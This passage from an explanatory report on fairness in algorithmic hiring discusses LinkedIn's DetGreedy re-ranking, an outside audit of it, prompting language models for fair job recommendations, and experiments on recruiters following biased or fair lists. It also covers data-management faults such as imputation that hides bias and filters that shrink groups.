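DetGreedy can also fail to meet its own minimums when there are four or more groups. Suppose the targets are 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. A member of the third group has the best score and takes first place. The first group's minimum fills second place, and a member of the fourth group takes third place on merit. Fourth place must then go to both a second person from the first group and a first person from the second group, which is impossible. Combinations of sex and age easily produce more than three groups.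 Geyik and colleagues propose two variants that look ahead to the next minimum, and a third that waits and then moves people up the list. They proved that the third always satisfies the minimums. In simulations with a million ranking tasks for each number of groups, DetGreedy kept the most high-scoring candidates near the top, so the stricter variants lose some relevance in order to meet the minimums.

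### What LinkedIn did, and what it does now

LinkedIn chose re-ranking because it works with any scoring model and can run last, after business rules such as hiding people who already work for the recruiter's company. Geyik and colleagues also found re-ranking easier than removing bias from the data or the training, because other features carry the same information about gender and the models keep changing. They saw it as a "fail-safe" that complements work on the data and the training. The method requires the company to know or infer each candidate's gender, and whether a vendor may lawfully use gender to rank people depends on the country.

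In 2018 LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw the re-ranked lists. The share of searches in which the results met every minimum rose from 33% to 95%. The average skew of the worse-off gender in the top 100 went from −0.259 to −0.011, or from about 77% of its target share to about 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number of positive replies they received did not change significantly, and LinkedIn extended the method to all users of the product. The message totals show that the new lists didn't deter recruiters, but they don't show whether recruiters contacted more women.

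LinkedIn's later statements are less specific about the algorithm. Fortune (2022) reported on Diversity Nudges, a tool that, according to Behzad and colleagues, tells recruiters when a group is under-represented in their results and suggests changes to the search filters. Unlike re-ranking, the nudges address the recruiter's choice of criteria. Jennifer Shappley, a LinkedIn vice president, told Fortune that women tend to list soft skills that recruiters often overlook, while men lean towards technical ones. A filter for technical skills could therefore screen out suitable women before any re-ranking begins.

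*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) separates equal treatment by the AI from equity in the product as a whole. According to Behzad and colleagues, LinkedIn checks equal treatment with measures such as predictive parity, looks first for remedies that don't use demographic data, and uses such data cautiously when it considers this justified. Nudges belong to product equity. A model that correctly predicts that women reply less often could pass the equal treatment test, so any correction would have to come through product equity. Erran Berger, an engineering leader at LinkedIn, told HR Dive that the company wants to make sure it is "launching unbiased models" for its Hiring Assistant. This is an aim and doesn't show whether DetGreedy or anything like it orders the agent's lists.

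Behzad and colleagues investigated from outside LinkedIn. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 searches in Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of LinkedIn Recruiter, and collected data on about 26,000 candidates, whose gender they inferred mainly from first names. In nearly every search for a specific position, women held less than their target share of the first 25 places, but the gap had almost disappeared by about the 75th place. At the end of each of the first four pages, the skew for the worse-off gender was significantly worse than the −0.011 that LinkedIn had reported.

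The auditors conclude that LinkedIn probably still uses some kind of group-aware re-ranking, because the gap shrinks further down the list. That evidence is weak, since any ranking approaches the pool's proportions near the end of the pool, and six of the eight most complete lists had fewer than 200 candidates. Other figures suggest that LinkedIn isn't using the 2019 form of DetGreedy. That algorithm's minimums guarantee that a group with at least one place holds more than half its target share, so its skew can't fall below −0.69. The audit recorded skews for women as low as about −1.5, or 22% of the target. Errors in the inferred genders or differences between Recruiter Lite and the full product could explain some of this, but either way, recruiters who look only at the first page see fewer women than the 2018 results would suggest.

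### Spreading applicants over vacancies

None of these methods reduces crowding, because they compare groups, and crowding affects everyone who receives the same advice. Mashayekhi and colleagues list two aims for platforms that want to reduce it: balancing how many recommendations each vacancy and job seeker receives, and recommending vacancies where a person has a good chance against the competition.

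The first can be a simple cap on how many lists each vacancy appears in. In the earlier example, four job seekers all had A and B as their best two vacancies, and nobody was sent to C or D. Suppose everyone's match scores are 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.5 for D, and the cap is two lists per vacancy. The four people could then get A and C, A and D, B and C, and B and D. Every vacancy now appears equally often, and up to four people can find a job instead of two. The total match score falls from 6.0 to 5.2, or 13%. The cap also creates a new inequality, because the first person's list totals 1.4 and the fourth person's only 1.2, although they are equally well suited. Rotating who gets the best list would even this out over time.

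*ReCon*, the source of that example, builds the balance into training. It adds a term based on optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the best way to match one distribution to another. Here, the term spreads job seekers over vacancies with as little loss of relevance as possible. A weight sets how much the spread matters relative to relevance, much as λ does in adversarial training.

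To pursue the second aim, a system has to predict how many others will apply. If four equally good people apply for A, each has a 25% chance, while a sole applicant for C would have little competition. But if the system sends all four to C, C becomes just as crowded, so the system has to update its estimates with each recommendation. A platform also can't see most applications made through other sites, so it will underestimate the competition for widely advertised vacancies, which are probably the most crowded.

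### Asking a language model to be fair

When the recommender is a language model, an easier remedy to try is adding an instruction to be fair. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) tested this in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* on Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, small models from 2023 and 2024. For each of 300 users of the job board CareerBuilder, they gave a model ten jobs from the person's application history and asked for five more job titles. One version of the request referred to "this user". Others replaced those words with "her", "him" or "them", or with a social role that suggests age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen".

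They then measured how similar each group's list was to the one for "this user" and calculated the gap between the most and least similar lists. A gap of zero means that all groups' lists changed equally. They tried a plain request and three meant to make the recommendations fairer. One told the model that it was an unbiased recommender, another told it to reflect on possible biases and be fair to every group, and the third named the attribute to be fair about.

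| Model and attribute | Plain request | Unbiased role | General instruction | Attribute named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, gender | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Llama 3.1, gender | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Mistral, gender | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| Gemma 2, age | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.1, age | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| Mistral, age | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |

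For age, the instructions narrowed the gap in eight of nine cases. Llama with the general instruction did best, with a 74% improvement on a related measure, the standard deviation between groups. For gender, the instructions widened the gap in seven of nine cases, perhaps because the gap was small to begin with and mentioning bias drew attention to the pronoun. Accuracy stayed about the same, except that telling Llama it was an unbiased recommender made its job suggestions worse.

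The measure counts any difference between groups as bias, although a college student and a senior citizen may well want different jobs. It also counts a model as fair even if it changes everybody's list by the same large amount. Rotar and colleagues found another problem in a parallel test on news recommendation. When the instruction named gender, the models recommended far more stories about women to "her". They could not check for this in job recommendations because job titles rarely contain gendered words.

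Prompt instructions were also unreliable in the earlier tests with Japanese CVs and those by Gerszberg and colleagues. An employer who relies on one should therefore measure the results before and after adding it, and again whenever the vendor changes the model.

### Why companies seldom adopt these methods

Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who built recommenders at seven large technology companies for *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025). All 11 spent 10% or less of their time on fairness and more than half of it on building and testing models. The interviews took place in 2022 and covered recommenders in general, so recruiting teams today may work differently.

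The practitioners rarely took fairness measures or remedies from research. Some had no time to read papers, and one said that a published measure still has to be turned into a formula for the particular product. Instead, they started with measures from earlier projects, which were often undocumented, and typically wrote more than five new ones per project. Existing measures assume a few groups, but some of their systems had thousands. They also avoided using ready-made remedies on live systems. One engineer called a large drop in performance "a disaster", but nobody treated unfairness as that kind of emergency.

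Timing also matters. At one company, the legal team joined while the engineers were collecting data and told them plainly which features they could not use. The fairness team usually joined after the model was live, and the engineers could decide whether to follow its advice. They normally agreed to remove a single feature, but advice that meant a lot of work needed "another broader discussion".

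Companies probably favour the weakest fairness remedies. Deleting a sensitive feature is quick, and legal teams already ask for it, but other features often reveal the same information. Adversarial training changes the model that engineers spend most of their time improving, and it reduces accuracy on their main measures. Re-ranking falls in between, since a separate team can add it at the end and switch it off if something goes wrong. LinkedIn gave similar reasons for choosing DetGreedy, a re-ranking algorithm.

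Even a company that wants to make its recommendations fairer can lack a clear goal. One engineer had to give job seekers in one region equal selection rates while making sure advertisers in several other regions followed different rules. The team had time for only some of these aims, although they did not conflict. Yan and colleagues recommend that fairness teams join at the start of a project and that companies make keeping up with research part of the job.

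## Do fairer recommendations lead to fairer hiring?

Re-ranking changes a list, but a recruiter still chooses from it. Whether a fairer list leads to fairer hiring depends on how closely recruiters follow it and on how they would have chosen without it.

### How recruiters choose without software

The human baseline comes from the correspondence studies described earlier, which used paired fictitious applications. Gao and colleagues summarise the two best-known American ones. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, employers contacted about 6.5% of applicants with Black-sounding names, and the rate for White-sounding names was about 3.2 percentage points higher. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names. The two studies covered different employers and jobs, so the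 smaller gap does not prove that discrimination halved.

*Hiring as Exploration* cites a study in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV, and another from Eastern Europe in which hiring managers paid less attention to CVs with Roma-sounding names. A fairer ranking can move a candidate up the list, but the recruiter may still spend less time on their CV.

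### Choosing from a fairer list

LinkedIn's 2018 trial of DetGreedy, the re-ranking algorithm described above, did not establish whether recruiters contacted more women. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, studied that question in a simulation. They took three lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half. They recruited 1,079 people online to act as employers and asked them to pick four workers, in order of preference, for each of three jobs. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own order, some a random order, and some an order produced by DetGreedy with a target of 42% women, which puts the first woman third and the second fifth.

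| Job | Measure | TaskRabbit order | Random order | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | Women among first choices | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving assistance | Women among all four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | Women among first choices | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing | Women among all four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | Women among first choices | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
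| Shopping | Women among all four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

DetGreedy had a large effect on first choices and a much smaller one on the four choices together, so it matters most when an employer hires one person. Random order achieved more than half of DetGreedy's gain in five of the six rows, so much of the benefit came from removing TaskRabbit's order.

The effect also depended on the workers' records. On one list, men had completed far more tasks than women, and DetGreedy raised women's share of the four choices for moving jobs only from 16.5% to 18.4%. On another, where their records were similar, it raised the share from 11.9% to 21.6%. On the third, women already received more than 40% of the choices for every job, and re-ranking changed little.

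Sühr and colleagues also swapped the genders on every list, so that men became the minority. With DetGreedy, men in the minority received 30.9% of choices for moving jobs, against 28.5% for women in the minority. For shopping jobs, men received 28.7%, against 32.9% for women. The lists were otherwise identical, so the difference came from participants' ideas about who suits which job. Some participants wrote that they chose people from the bottom of the list to give beginners a chance, or favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another.

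The effect in real recruiting is probably larger or smaller than in the simulation, and it is hard to know which. All ten workers fit on one screen, so nobody missed a candidate by failing to scroll, which would make position matter less than usual. But the researchers told participants that the algorithm had used full résumés the participants could not see, which gave them a reason to trust the order.

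### Choosing from a biased list

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct an unfair recommender. They gave 528 American participants a job description, five CVs and four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two CVs belonged to White men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded the 15% of trials in which a participant picked him. Every remaining choice therefore favoured one group by two to one.

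The recommendations came from a simulation, which let the researchers set the bias. They based the moderate level on the rates at which three embedding models had preferred White candidates. These are the results for the eight higher-status occupations, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner:

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring White men | Share of participants' choices favouring White men |
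|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White men | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White men | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White men | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White men | 0% | 9% |

Participants who had no recommendations treated the groups equally. Those given moderately biased recommendations reproduced the bias almost exactly, whichever group it favored. Participants resisted only when the bias was severe, and even then they followed the recommendations about nine times in ten.

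This seems to contradict Sühr and colleagues, whose participants kept some of their own preferences. The results probably differ because Wilson and colleagues made the four candidates equally good. Following the software did not mean choosing a worse candidate, so the experiment mostly measured how people break ties. Recruiters with long lists of applicants break many ties, but they would presumably ignore a recommendation more often when the CVs clearly differ. Together, the two experiments suggest that a fairer list changes choices most when candidates are hard to tell apart and the employer has no firm idea of who belongs in the job.

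### The case for the algorithm

If people follow recommendations this closely, replacing a recruiter's first impression with a fair score could reduce discrimination across thousands of decisions. The best evidence for this comes from studies that compare software with recruiters on the same applicants.

For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job in the United States and received 726 applications, about three-quarters of them from men. They invited all the applicants to answer five written interview questions, telling some that software would assess the answers and others that a hiring team would. When applicants expected a hiring team, 52% of women and 60% of men finished the interview. When they expected software, women's completion rate was 18 percentage points higher and men's was 13 lower.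 In a survey, women in the technology industry expected more bias from people than from AI.

The researchers then paid 507 technology workers, most with hiring experience, to score four applicants each out of 100. Evaluators who saw first names scored women 2.9 points lower than men, while those who saw no names scored them the same. When evaluators saw both the names and the software's scores, which did not differ by gender, the gap was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The improvement was largest among evaluators who believed that men are better web developers. They scored women 5.6 points below men without the software's scores, but almost the same as men with those scores. Combining both experiments, the researchers estimated that women's share at the 90th percentile of scores was about two and a half times as high with AI as without it.

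Two details weaken this result. The average gender gap was smaller with AI scores than without them, but the reduction was statistically significant only near the top of the distribution. Hiding names worked at least as well as adding the software, so an employer whose only problem is that evaluators react to names has a cheaper remedy.

*Hiring as Exploration* makes a stronger claim, that software can choose better people and a more diverse group at once. These are the figures from its simulation, in which the exploring model is the one that favours applicants it is uncertain about:

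| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The recruiters' preferences had almost no relationship with who was hired. If anything, the applicants they most wanted to interview did slightly worse. The usual argument that diversity lowers quality depends on the current ranking being accurate, and the recruiters' ranking was not. Even without data on race, ethnicity or gender, the exploring model still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

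In a more recent study, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. The tool worked only from transcripts. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the tool's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the share of people from under-represented racial groups was over 7 points higher. A year later the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. The tool's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a new job, who had left unemployment and who held a senior post. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of the first answer influenced their scores for the rest.

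*Computer says 'no'* (2023) reports a similar finding from a field study by Pisanelli, in which automated CV screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with screening by recruiters.

### Why the comparison can mislead

These studies compare recruiters with particular algorithms, and an employer may buy a different one. The conventional model in *Hiring as Exploration*, which is closer to what vendors usually sell, had the highest estimated hiring rate but more than halved the Black and Hispanic share. A firm that looked only at hires would have judged it a success. The web developer result also depended on the particular tool, whose scores happened to show no gender gap.

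The second problem is scale. A prejudiced recruiter affects only the applicants that recruiter handles, while a biased model affects applicants to every company that uses it. Wilson and colleagues found that the people who use a model's recommendations pass on moderate bias almost undiminished, which makes the problem worse. But a vendor that removes a gap from its scores also does so for all its customers at once, which no training course for recruiters can match. Scale therefore makes testing more valuable, but it doesn't favour either side of the argument.

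Errors shared across employers are harder to address. Suppose a well-qualified person applies to five employers, and each has a 50% chance of rejecting her by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, all five will reject her about 3% of the time. If all five employers use the same model on the same CV, they will all reject her 50% of the time. The average rejection rate is the same in both cases, so comparing averages cannot detect the difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports on what it describes as the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real-world use, which found concerning patterns of this kind.

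Seen this way, some of the recruiters' inconsistency helped applicants. In the Fortune 500 firm, applications were assigned to screeners by chance, and some screeners were stricter than others. Applicants who passed strict screeners did no better later on than those who passed lenient ones. The variation was noise to the firm, but it meant that an applicant might do better by applying again. None of the comparisons above measures this benefit, because each covers only one employer.

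The measures of quality are also weak. "Eventually hired" means the firm's own interviewers liked the person. *Hiring as Exploration* finds similar results using performance ratings and promotions, but only for a small subset of workers. The LinkedIn outcomes in the interview study come from other employers, which is an advantage, but a new job title may be a step down, and success in the labour market partly reflects who faces discrimination. Zhao and Wei rightly treat a gain on a company's private records as evidence about the task it measured, not as proof of better hiring or job performance.

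Finally, a firm learns how interviews turn out only for the people it interviews, which is known as the selective labels problem. *Hiring as Exploration* addresses it in three ways. It checks whether, among interviewed applicants, those with high model scores were hired more often. It estimates results for the other applicants from interviewed applicants with similar CVs. It also uses the chance assignment of applicants to strict or lenient screeners to study borderline applicants, whom one screener would have interviewed and another would not. All three methods suggest that the models choose better than the recruiters, and this agreement is reassuring because each method relies on different assumptions. The estimates are probably least reliable for the exploring model, because it is designed to pick the kinds of people for whom the firm has the fewest comparisons.

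There is fairly good evidence that a well-chosen algorithm can discriminate less than recruiters at a given stage of hiring, but not that algorithms generally do. In 2025, Fabris and colleagues considered it an open question which types of algorithmic hiring, if any, are less biased than low-tech alternatives. The later interview study answers that question for one tool in one industry.

### What human review adds

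Employers often respond to concerns about biased software by keeping a person in charge, and European law requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that such human review often adds little. Hiring experience made no detectable difference to how closely participants followed the recommendations. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor chose mostly White shortlists far less often when the software strongly favoured non-White candidates for higher-status jobs than when they chose without it. Wilson and Caliskan therefore argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that policies relying on a human in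 the loop fall short.

The university's announcement gives a more hopeful account of one remedy. It reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious links between ideas. The evidence for this is thin, because in the paper the effect differs between high-status and low-status jobs, and none of the individual comparisons is statistically significant.

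The evaluators in the web developer experiment were more independent. Only 8% of their scores fell within five points of the software's. Evaluators who saw the software's scores gave 56 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 among those who did not. The software's own average was 31, so seeing its scores moved evaluators only part of the way towards it. Their judgment helped women in the middle of the field, where they placed more women than the software did alone. But they were also more likely to go below the AI score for a woman than for a man, so some of the old bias remained.

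The results may differ because the reviewers had different tasks. Evaluators in the web developer study read written answers and scored each applicant, while Wilson and colleagues' participants picked names from a short list with the recommendations marked. An employer could ask reviewers to record their own scores before they see the software's. This should limit the spread of the software's bias, because people tend to discount AI advice that conflicts with an opinion they have already formed, according to research that the web developer study cites. But it would also make reviewers less likely to let the software correct their own prejudices. Scoring first would not help candidates the software left off the list, since a reviewer who checks only the top 25 never sees them.

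### Jobs and pay

None of the ranked-list experiments tracked whether candidates got jobs. LinkedIn's trial involved real recruiters but did not count hires. Jabarian and Henkel's trial of AI voice interviews did count offers and job starts, but it changed the interviewer rather than the recommendations.

Automation can also undo at one stage of hiring the fairness it gains at another. In the 2026 interview study, the researchers randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to different kinds of interview or none. When applicants only had to confirm their interest, 85% stayed in the process, compared with 68% for a live online interview and 40% for a recorded one, which applicants complete alone. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, but equally likely to confirm their interest when there was no interview. The AI tool then scored women higher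 than the recruiters did, but some of the women it might have favoured had already left. Applicants' beliefs also mattered. In a separate survey experiment, people thought that recorded interviews meant more competition and a less fair process.

The trials that measure employment most directly come from public employment services, which can link advice to later work. In the Danish trial described earlier, advice on occupations raised earnings where few people received it but stopped helping where most did. Most online advice tells unemployed people to broaden their search to related occupations, but Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), working with France Travail in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, used data on beliefs and search behaviour to identify a large group of pessimistic job seekers whose main problems were low effort and low aspirations. They compared a standard recommendation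 of occupations with support meant to motivate this group. The motivational support increased how much people searched, raised the lowest wage they would accept and improved their chances of returning to work, as the researchers had predicted.

This matters for recommenders that learn from clicks, because people may click on jobs below their level out of taste or discouragement, and a fairness constraint on the list cannot separate the two. Women and minority applicants who expect discrimination have particular reason to seek lower-level jobs, so support of this kind might narrow gaps between groups, but the trial targeted beliefs rather than protected groups.

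France Travail's two earlier experiments with job recommenders recorded hires as well as clicks and applications. Without a control group, they allow comparisons between algorithms but cannot show whether recommendations helped anyone find work. Participants were also self-selected, with only about one in five of those invited agreeing to take part. The 2023 experiment did reveal a problem that comparing lists would miss. Under the agency's scoring system at the time, 15.4% of job seekers had no recommended vacancies, and 49% had fewer than the intended ten. Job seekers with an empty list need recommendations before a fair order can matter to them. The researchers built a simpler approximation of the system that always produces ten.

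## What does responsible data management require?

Every comparison between recruiters and software depends on records of who applied, what skills they had and what happened to them. Employers need the same records to check their own tools, and errors in the records can hide a bias as easily as create one.

Stoyanovich and colleagues define responsible data management as building ethical and legal considerations into every stage of collecting, analysing and using data, whether or not the system involves AI. They criticise fairness research for concentrating on the "last mile", where a model produces its output. By then, someone has chosen the data, filled in missing values and discarded some of it. They also argue that responsibility continues after launch and always rests with a person, even if software does some of the legal compliance work.

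The table lists a typical fault at each stage of handling a candidate's data, from collection to deletion, along with a check that can catch it and the record needed for that check.

| Stage | Typical fault | Check | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A vendor copies profiles that people posted for another purpose | Trace a sample of profiles back to their source | Source, date, purpose, and what the vendor told the person |
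| Labelling | Recruiters use the same label for different things | Have two people label the same sample | The rule, who applied it, and when |
| Cleaning | Software fills blanks with the commonest value | Compare each group's share before and after | Number of blanks and the rule for filling them |
| Joining and filtering | A step removes more of one group than another | Count each group after every step | Records in and out at each step |
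| Training | The data include too few people from a small group | Count every combination of groups | A description of the data and of the model |
| Use | The vendor reuses candidates' data for its own products | Compare actual uses with the contract | Each use, its purpose and the model version |
| Retention | Every update restarts the time limit | Search for records past the limit | Period and reason for each kind of data |
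| Deletion | Copies and backups survive | Search every system for a deleted person | Log of requests and of what staff deleted |

### Collection

The fullest public evidence on how recruiting vendors handle data comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Its *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes audits, conducted between August 2023 and May 2024, of companies that develop or provide tools for sourcing, screening and selection. The companies volunteered, so those with worse practices may not have taken part. The audits also excluded generative AI tools, which recruiters now use widely.

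Most of the vendors collected little more than names, contact details, experience, skills and qualifications. The main problem was with vendors that run databases of potential candidates. They copied profiles in bulk from job networking sites and social media, or bought them from data brokers, and combined information from millions of people. Some could not show that this use was compatible with the purpose for which people had supplied the information. One had bought profiles in bulk without checking where the broker got them. Candidates and recruiters rarely knew about these practices.

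An employer can easily test its vendor by picking 50 suggested candidates at random and asking where each profile came from, when the vendor obtained it, and how the vendor informed the person. A vendor that keeps provenance records, which show where data came from and what was done to it, can answer in minutes. One vendor in the audits had everyone's email address but told nobody that it held their data. It claimed that telling them would take disproportionate effort, but it had not considered the available ways to do it.

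Employers also have to decide which details a tool needs. Stoyanovich and colleagues argued in 2020 that an employer should show that each feature is relevant to job performance, because a model can find a strong correlation that comes from noise or past bias. One vendor in the ICO's audits collected no more than ten years of job experience. This reduces the personal data collected and probably also hides some of what a long career reveals about age. But collecting less can make a model less accurate. Vendors consistently named this trade-off, though several had never written it down.

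### Labelling

A label can be wrong even if no recruiter is prejudiced. Suppose one recruiter marks applicants who withdraw as "rejected" and another leaves them unmarked. A model trained on both sets of records will learn to treat some applicants who withdrew as unsuitable. If women withdraw more often, as they did when the employer in the 2026 interview study asked for a recorded interview, the model will learn to rank women lower.

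The ICO recommends clear labelling rules, particularly for unusual cases. A simple check is to have two people label the same 200 applications independently, then see whether they disagree more often about one group than another. Recruiters' corrections also need this check when software is trained on them, because each correction becomes a new label. One vendor, for example, let recruiters change inaccurate grades and trained its tool on the changes.

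### Blank answers

In an invented example, 50 men and 50 women apply for jobs, and the employer selects 20 of the men and 10 of the women. The selection rates are 40% for men and 20% for women, so the impact ratio is 0.5. Five of the men and 20 of the women leave the question about gender blank, and the employer rejects all 25 of them.

The employer's analyst now has 45 men, 30 women and 25 people whose gender is blank. The analyst uses mode imputation, which fills every blank with the most common value, here "male". The file then lists 70 men and 30 women, so the 20 selected men are 28.6% of the men on file, and the 10 selected women are 33.3% of the women.

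| Treatment of the blanks | Men | Women | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 50 | 50 | 40% | 20% | 0.50, women behind |
| Filled with the commonest value | 70 | 30 | 28.6% | 33.3% | 0.86, men behind |
| Dropped | 45 | 30 | 44.4% | 33.3% | 0.75, women behind |

The record no longer shows the bias against women, and women even seem to have a small lead. The ratio is also above the 0.8 warning threshold. Dropping the blanks is less misleading but still hides half of the gap.

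The safest treatment is to keep "not stated" as a separate group. Nobody in that group was selected, compared with 40% of people who answered. If leaving the answer blank had nothing to do with selection, a result this extreme would occur less than one time in a thousand, so the analyst would know that something was wrong, though not which group was disadvantaged.

The example follows a case in Stoyanovich and colleagues, who point out that mode imputation is a common setting in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Mode imputation also records non-binary applicants as men if the form offers only "male", "female" and a blank. A more sophisticated method that estimates the missing value would still choose "male" or "female", because the form contains no other answer.

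Missing values are rarely random, because people tend to withhold information that could count against them. Stoyanovich and colleagues describe an imaginary data scientist, Ann, whose job platform works less well for older people and often matches them with jobs that pay less than they expect. Many older users had left "years of experience" empty because they feared age discrimination, and Ann's software filled in the most common value. If that value is three years, the software records a 58-year-old with 30 years of experience as having only three. The platform uses experience to estimate the salary a person wants, so it matches this user with low-paying jobs.

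Ann could have caught this by comparing the number of blanks in each age group before filling them. Fixing it is harder, and running the same code on everyone does not mean treating them alike, whichever method she chooses. Calculating experience from the dates on each CV would be more accurate, but it would also recover the information that these people had tried to hide. Treating "not stated" as its own value would respect their choice but produce worse matches.

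### Filters and joins

Software also drops records before training, which may change the makeup of the data. A filter keeps only records that meet a condition, and a join of two tables commonly keeps only people who appear in both. For example, filtering for postal codes in one of Manhattan's richest districts can change the racial mix of a file even though the filter doesn't use race.

Suppose an employer starts with 1,000 past applicants and prepares them in three steps.

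| Step | Men left | Women left | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past applicants | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Keep people without a career gap of over six months | 540 | 280 | 34% |
| Join with the results of an online test | 459 | 210 | 31% |
| Keep people who live within 30 km | 390 | 160 | 29% |

None of the steps uses sex as a criterion, and each has a plausible reason, yet women's share falls from 40% to 29%. An engineer who looked only at the finished file would see few women and might blame the applicant pool. The counts show that the filter on career gaps reduced women's share the most.

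Some systems replace each word with a pretrained embedding, and rare non-Western names may not have one. If the system then drops records without an embedding, it removes people from particular ethnic groups.

Counting by hand is tedious because a typical program mixes several libraries and turns tables into grids of numbers. Grafberger and colleagues built a software library, mlinspect, that does the counting automatically for Python programs that use popular libraries. It first converts the program into a graph of its steps, such as "filter", "join" and "fill blanks". It then measures each group's share before and after every step and flags large changes. It can also track each record's lineage, meaning the original records it came from, from one library to the next. *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (2024) reports that the extra work per record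 is constant, so checking a file twice as long adds about twice as much work.

The tool requires data on each person's group, and it cannot determine whether a change in a group's share is justified. A filter for a nursing licence, for example, will reduce the share of men, but a hospital should keep the filter. The warning is useful because someone then has to give a reason for the filter.

### Small groups and training

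Too little data about a group makes a model less accurate for its members. Stoyanovich and colleagues distinguish two versions of this problem. A training set that is 2% African American is unrepresentative if African Americans are 13% of the population. A training set that is 0.2% Native American may match the population exactly, but the model can still treat Native Americans as outliers because there are so few of them in the data.

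A coverage check therefore counts the people in every combination of features instead of comparing percentages. In a training set of 10,000 people, 0.2% is 20 people. Dividing them by two sexes and four age bands gives eight cells, with two or three people in each. To have at least 30 people per cell, an engineer would need to find 220 more. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, who developed the method, recommend taking cost into account when collecting the missing data. In their experiments, adding this data made a classifier more accurate for minority groups.

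The right minimum amount of data depends on the task, so a single threshold for every model is crude. Adding data also doesn't help if the new records come from employers who discriminated. A vendor rushing to meet the minimum might buy scraped profiles.

Most vendors in the ICO's audits knew that unbalanced data could cause bias, but not all of them used representative samples. Some had removed demographic details and proxies instead, and others accepted the risk. One vendor had split its entire database at random into training, testing and validation sets, and it was unclear how the vendor kept the sets separate. If the same people appear in training and testing, the model seems more accurate than it is.

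The ICO suggests k-fold cross-validation to reduce the amount of personal data needed. With five folds, an engineer divides the records into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. Each test would include only about four of the 20 Native Americans, too few to measure anything reliably, so minimising data conflicts with testing for small groups.

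Training data can also need repair because of the relationships between features. Stoyanovich and colleagues give the example of a removals firm that scores job applicants. Sex affects how much weight people can lift on average, and the job requires lifting, so a difference between men's and women's scores may be acceptable if it comes entirely from lifting ability. A direct effect of sex on the score is discrimination. Salimi and colleagues propose editing the training records until the outcome no longer depends on sex among people with the same lifting ability. Someone must still decide which features can legitimately affect the score. If an employer counts "no career gaps" as a legitimate requirement, the repaired data will keep that requirement's effect on women.

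### Labels for data, models and rankings

People who use a dataset or a ranking seldom see how it was made. Several projects address this with documentation modeled on nutritional labels. A datasheet describes who is in a dataset, how the data were collected and cleaned, and what the dataset is suitable for. A model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. An employer could use both to notice, for instance, that a vendor trained its model for nursing jobs mostly on data about engineers.

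Ranking Facts is a label for a ranked list that shows which attributes the score uses, how much each counts, how easily the order would change, and how groups fare near the top. Its published example ranks university computer science departments, but a recruiter could use the same information. If a tiny change in the weight on recent logins would reorder candidates 5 to 15, the recruiter has little reason to stop reading at number ten.

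Stoyanovich and colleagues find two weaknesses in such labels. People mostly write them by hand, and each describes a single component. A vendor that retrains its model every month will soon have an outdated model card, and a hiring system may combine one supplier's CV parser with another's ranking software, which no single label would cover. The researchers want programs to generate the labels as a by-product of the computation. This would keep the labels current, but they could only include information available to the program, so they would not show that a broker had scraped the profiles.

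### Use by the vendor

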